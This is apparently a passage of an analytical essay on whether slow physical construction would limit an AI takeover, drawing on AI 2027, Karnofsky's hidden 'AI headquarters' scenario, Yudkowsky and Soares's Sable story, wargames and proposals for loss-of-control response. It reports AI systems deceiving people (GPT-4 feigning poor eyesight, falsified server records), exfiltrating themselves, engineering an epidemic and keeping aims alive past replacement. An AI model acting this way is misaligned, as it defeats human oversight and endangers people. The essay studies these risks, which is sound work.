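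The forecasts behind the scenario have changed several times. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of programming three to five years later than the original model had. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the median forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, from late 2029 to mid-2028. An August revision moved the forecasts slightly earlier again. In the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, everyone involved expected that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed progress.

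The software forecasts are thus close to their original dates, but they cover only when an industrial build-up could start, not how long it would take. If the software arrives on the original schedule and the robots arrive years later, people would have longer to respond than they do in the scenario.

Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes the sceptics' case for a takeoff that lasts decades, in which AI gets a little smarter, automates a few more factories, uses the chips they make to get smarter still, and so on. *AI 2027* answers that better algorithms do more with the same chips, so ten times the algorithmic progress would make AI improve five times as fast overall. This is a reasonable argument that machine thought could speed up. Better algorithms could also make each robot more useful, but building robots would still require physical materials, such as copper for their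 motors.

### An army of ordinary minds

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, supposes in his Cold Takes blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that each copy of an AI can do what a skilled person could do from a computer. He assumes that training the first such system takes 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ a second. The computing power used for training could then run the system for a total of 10¹⁶ seconds, which is enough for 300 million copies to work for a year. That many copies would equal about 6 percent of the world's working-age population. His argument depends on the number of copies and doesn't require the AI to be especially clever or to think faster than we do.

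Karnofsky agrees that people could make things harder for the AIs by switching off servers, so in his scenario the AIs look for an "AI headquarters", a place where they can run computers and factories safely. Human allies might buy or rent it in their own names. The AIs might also use a company's own servers and falsify records so that they appeared to be doing their normal work. Governments might hesitate to attack the headquarters once it had weapons, as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

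A leading AI chip of the early 2020s does roughly 10¹⁵ calculations a second, enough by his figures to run about ten copies. Ten thousand copies, the equivalent of a large research staff, would need only 1,000 chips and could hide quite easily, because a customer renting that many looks like any other business. A million copies couldn't hide, because they would need 100,000 chips, as many as xAI's first Memphis data centre, and as much electricity as a small city.

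Karnofsky expects some warning signs before AIs attacked but doubts that people would act on them in time. He compares this to revolutions, which can go from quiet to open fighting very quickly. His comparison leaves out that revolutionaries already have bodies and can often get guns. AIs would first have to acquire robots and military equipment, which would be slow and conspicuous.

Karnofsky thinks people may do the slow physical work for the AIs. Companies and armies that find AI useful would put it in charge of vehicles, robots and drones, and each purchase would look sensible at the time. The AIs would behave well while their numbers grew, and the physical work would be finished by the time they turned on people.

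Keeping AI rare wouldn't necessarily remove the danger. In a world with few AIs and plenty of computers, an AI that broke into enough servers would have little competition for the remaining computers. It could copy itself, earn money and rent more of them without building anything.

### Sable's need for people

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares tell a story about an AI named Sable. It secretly gets copies of itself out of the company that made it, acquires money and computers, and works through people who often don't know who is employing them. Sable can't kill everyone while it depends on human workers to keep the power on and the chip factories running, so it arranges an epidemic that damages society without destroying it. With too few healthy workers, people turn to AI and robots to keep the economy going, and so build the replacements Sable needs. Yudkowsky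 and Soares present this as an illustration, not a forecast.

Slow action shapes the whole plot. Sable thinks much faster than its opponents but still has to wait for laboratories, deliveries and robot factories. So it creates an emergency in which people want to remove the delay themselves. This is psychologically believable, because governments cut years from vaccine development during the COVID-19 pandemic.

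The laboratory work is less convincing, because Sable has to get difficult biology right by directing other people, with few failures and without raising suspicion. In the mid-2025 randomised trial of language models, novices with AI advice were no more likely to complete the main sequence of laboratory tasks than those without it. A far more capable AI advising trained workers should do better, but each failed attempt would waste weeks and leave more evidence for investigators.

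### Hired hands

AI systems have already hired people to do tasks the systems couldn't do themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) describes a test in which the model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a visual puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight. Researchers had helped the model, and the job required only a screen.

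AI agents have also arranged for people to do physical work. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic had Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month, at a loss. When the shelves needed restocking, Claude emailed Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, which charged for the labour by the hour. In 2026 Andon Labs gave an AI agent a real shop in the city to run, and the agent recruited human staff. These cases show that workers will take instructions from an AI. They don't show that an AI could keep such a workforce secret, because people had set up all of these arrangements and were watching them.

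Hiring people gives an AI hands, but slow ones. A person still needs hours to drive across a state, and months to put up a building. The AI also takes on the risk that a helper will report it. If each helper has a probability p of doing so, the chance that none of n helpers does is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If each helper has a 1 percent chance of exposing a plan, a plan that needs 10 helpers stays secret 90 percent of the time. One that needs 100 stays secret 37 percent of the time, and one that needs 1,000 almost never does. That chance falls if each helper sees only an ordinary task, such as unpacking a delivery. But a project large enough to replace human industry would need many thousands of helpers, and some would have to understand what they were building.

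In *AI 2027*, the AI relies on human workers but has no secret project for them to report. They build robot factories openly, for high pay and with their government's approval, while the AI tells them what to do through phones and augmented-reality glasses.

### The price of waiting

The AIs in all three stories put off open conflict until they expect to win. The last AI in *AI 2027* waits especially long because each extra month makes it more powerful and people more trusting. Waiting removes much of the protection that slow action seems to offer, since an AI that can wait ten years for a factory doesn't need to build one quickly.

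But today's models don't last for years. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November, and OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra about as quickly. At one release every two months, a model that waited two and a half years would have about 15 successors, and new training might give each one different aims. Its company would probably have stopped running it long before the robots were ready.

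A patient AI would therefore have to pass its aims on to its successors, as Agent-4 does, or keep a secret copy running somewhere. Both are difficult, and people could catch it doing either. An AI that expected to be replaced within months might act early despite poor odds, or not act at all. In either case, slow action helps people, because no model has time to finish a long build-up by itself.

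This protection weakens as AI takes over more of the work of building AI. In the scenario, Agent-4 succeeds because OpenBrain has put it in charge of designing Agent-5.

### Breaking things takes fewer steps

All of these plans include a long period of construction. An AI that wanted only to cause damage could skip most of it. Jones argued in 2026 that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up its risks. AI has to improve every essential task to make an economy much more productive, but an attacker may need to disable only one to stop the economy from working.

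The complementarity that slows economic growth also makes the economy easy to damage. Under the formula from Jones and Tonetti's model, with σ at 1/2, unlimited free software would raise output by only about 2 percent. If software became a tenth as productive, output would fall by 15 percent, and at a hundredth it would fall by two thirds. With σ at 0.3, a fall to a tenth would already halve output.

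Slow construction can even favour the attacker, who can wreck a large power transformer in moments, while a replacement ordered in 2025 takes two and a half years to arrive. A new disease can cross the world within weeks, but regulators first authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna vaccines against COVID-19 about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome.

The formula exaggerates the danger somewhat. When something breaks, people find substitutes, ration what is left, bring old equipment back into use and repair the most important parts first. Many essential systems also have spares, which an attacker would have to disable too. Causing damage doesn't give an AI control, and it could harm the AI itself. An AI that cut off a country's electricity would shut down hospitals and data centres, possibly including the data centre it was running in. An AI whose goal was to take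 over a working economy would have good reasons to leave it intact. The asymmetry is therefore most worrying when people use AI as a weapon, or when an AI's own computers are somewhere else.

An AI could avoid the delay of building machines by taking over existing ones. In RAND's exercise on a "robot insurgency", AI agents seize control of vehicles, drones, water and power systems, and then factories. People had already done the slow work of building and connecting these for other purposes before the crisis began.

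### How quickly people react

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports how officials and researchers dealt with a simulated crisis while playing the US president's senior security advisers. The exercise ran four times from the spring of 2025, with 50 participants in total, 17 of them current or former officials. At the start of the scenario, a cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption elsewhere, and nobody knows who did it. A week later, the advisers learn that the attackers are AI agents outside anyone's control, which have spread through computer systems worldwide.

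The week's delay is part of the script, so it isn't evidence of how long a real investigation would take. The participants' difficulties are more informative. They wanted to mobilise against China if it had attacked, but wanted its help to lock down networks if rogue AI agents were responsible. They couldn't easily do both, so they couldn't respond decisively until they knew who had attacked. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible if the agents had spread as far as they had in the script. They also doubted that the government could shut down only the dangerous machines, or even had a list of them.

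Real delays in detecting and reporting an AI's actions can be much longer than a week. In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026), the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". A mind with a speed-up factor of 10 would experience two months as 20. This is a single minor case and no physical process caused the delay, but it happened at a company that studies its models' behaviour closely.

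The tip also did no apparent harm, because it was marked as spam. A tip leads to an arrest only if officers believe it and act on it. Ordinary human checks like this can stop an AI's action even if nobody knows an AI was behind it, and they work best when a person has to approve the next step. An agent that controls a machine directly can act without that approval.

Some planners want to prepare responses in advance. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) distinguishes cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from those where it would be impossible. He recommends automatic circuit breakers, similar to those in stock markets, for accidents, and containment with step-by-step escalation for an AI that resists. Where regaining control would be impossible, the only useful measures are limits set beforehand on what an AI can reach.

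*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three last resorts that one government could in principle use at short notice: knocking out electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, shutting down the global internet, and releasing specialised AI against the rogue one. The first two would also disrupt the payments, hospitals and communications that people need in an emergency, so leaders would want to be very sure before using them, and becoming sure takes time.

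### Where the delay makes a difference

Slow action nearly rules out a catastrophe in which an AI with only an internet connection builds its own industry and overthrows humanity within days or weeks. Power stations, mines and robot factories take far too long to build. The exception would be a technology such as molecular nanotechnology, if it worked and needed little preparation. An AI that needs electricity also can't kill everyone first and build its own industry afterwards.

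The slowness of physical action makes little difference to harm done through machines that already exist and take electronic commands, such as missiles, power grids and fleets of delivery drones. People's best protection against that harm is to limit what an AI can control. Slowness also doesn't prevent an AI from gaining influence by giving officials good advice, which takes months but creates nothing that an inspector could find. Nor does it prevent people from using an AI's knowledge to attack others, though they still have to do their own physical work and may fail at it.

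Slow physical action lengthens takeovers that depend on a large industrial build-up, probably by years. How much those years help depends on whether people have a reason to be suspicious and are willing to act on it. In *AI 2027*, people have the evidence and the means to stop Agent-4 more than a year before the factories are making a million robots a month. In the scenario's second ending, which starts from the same committee meeting with the same evidence and equally slow factories, the committee decides to slow down and humans stay in control.
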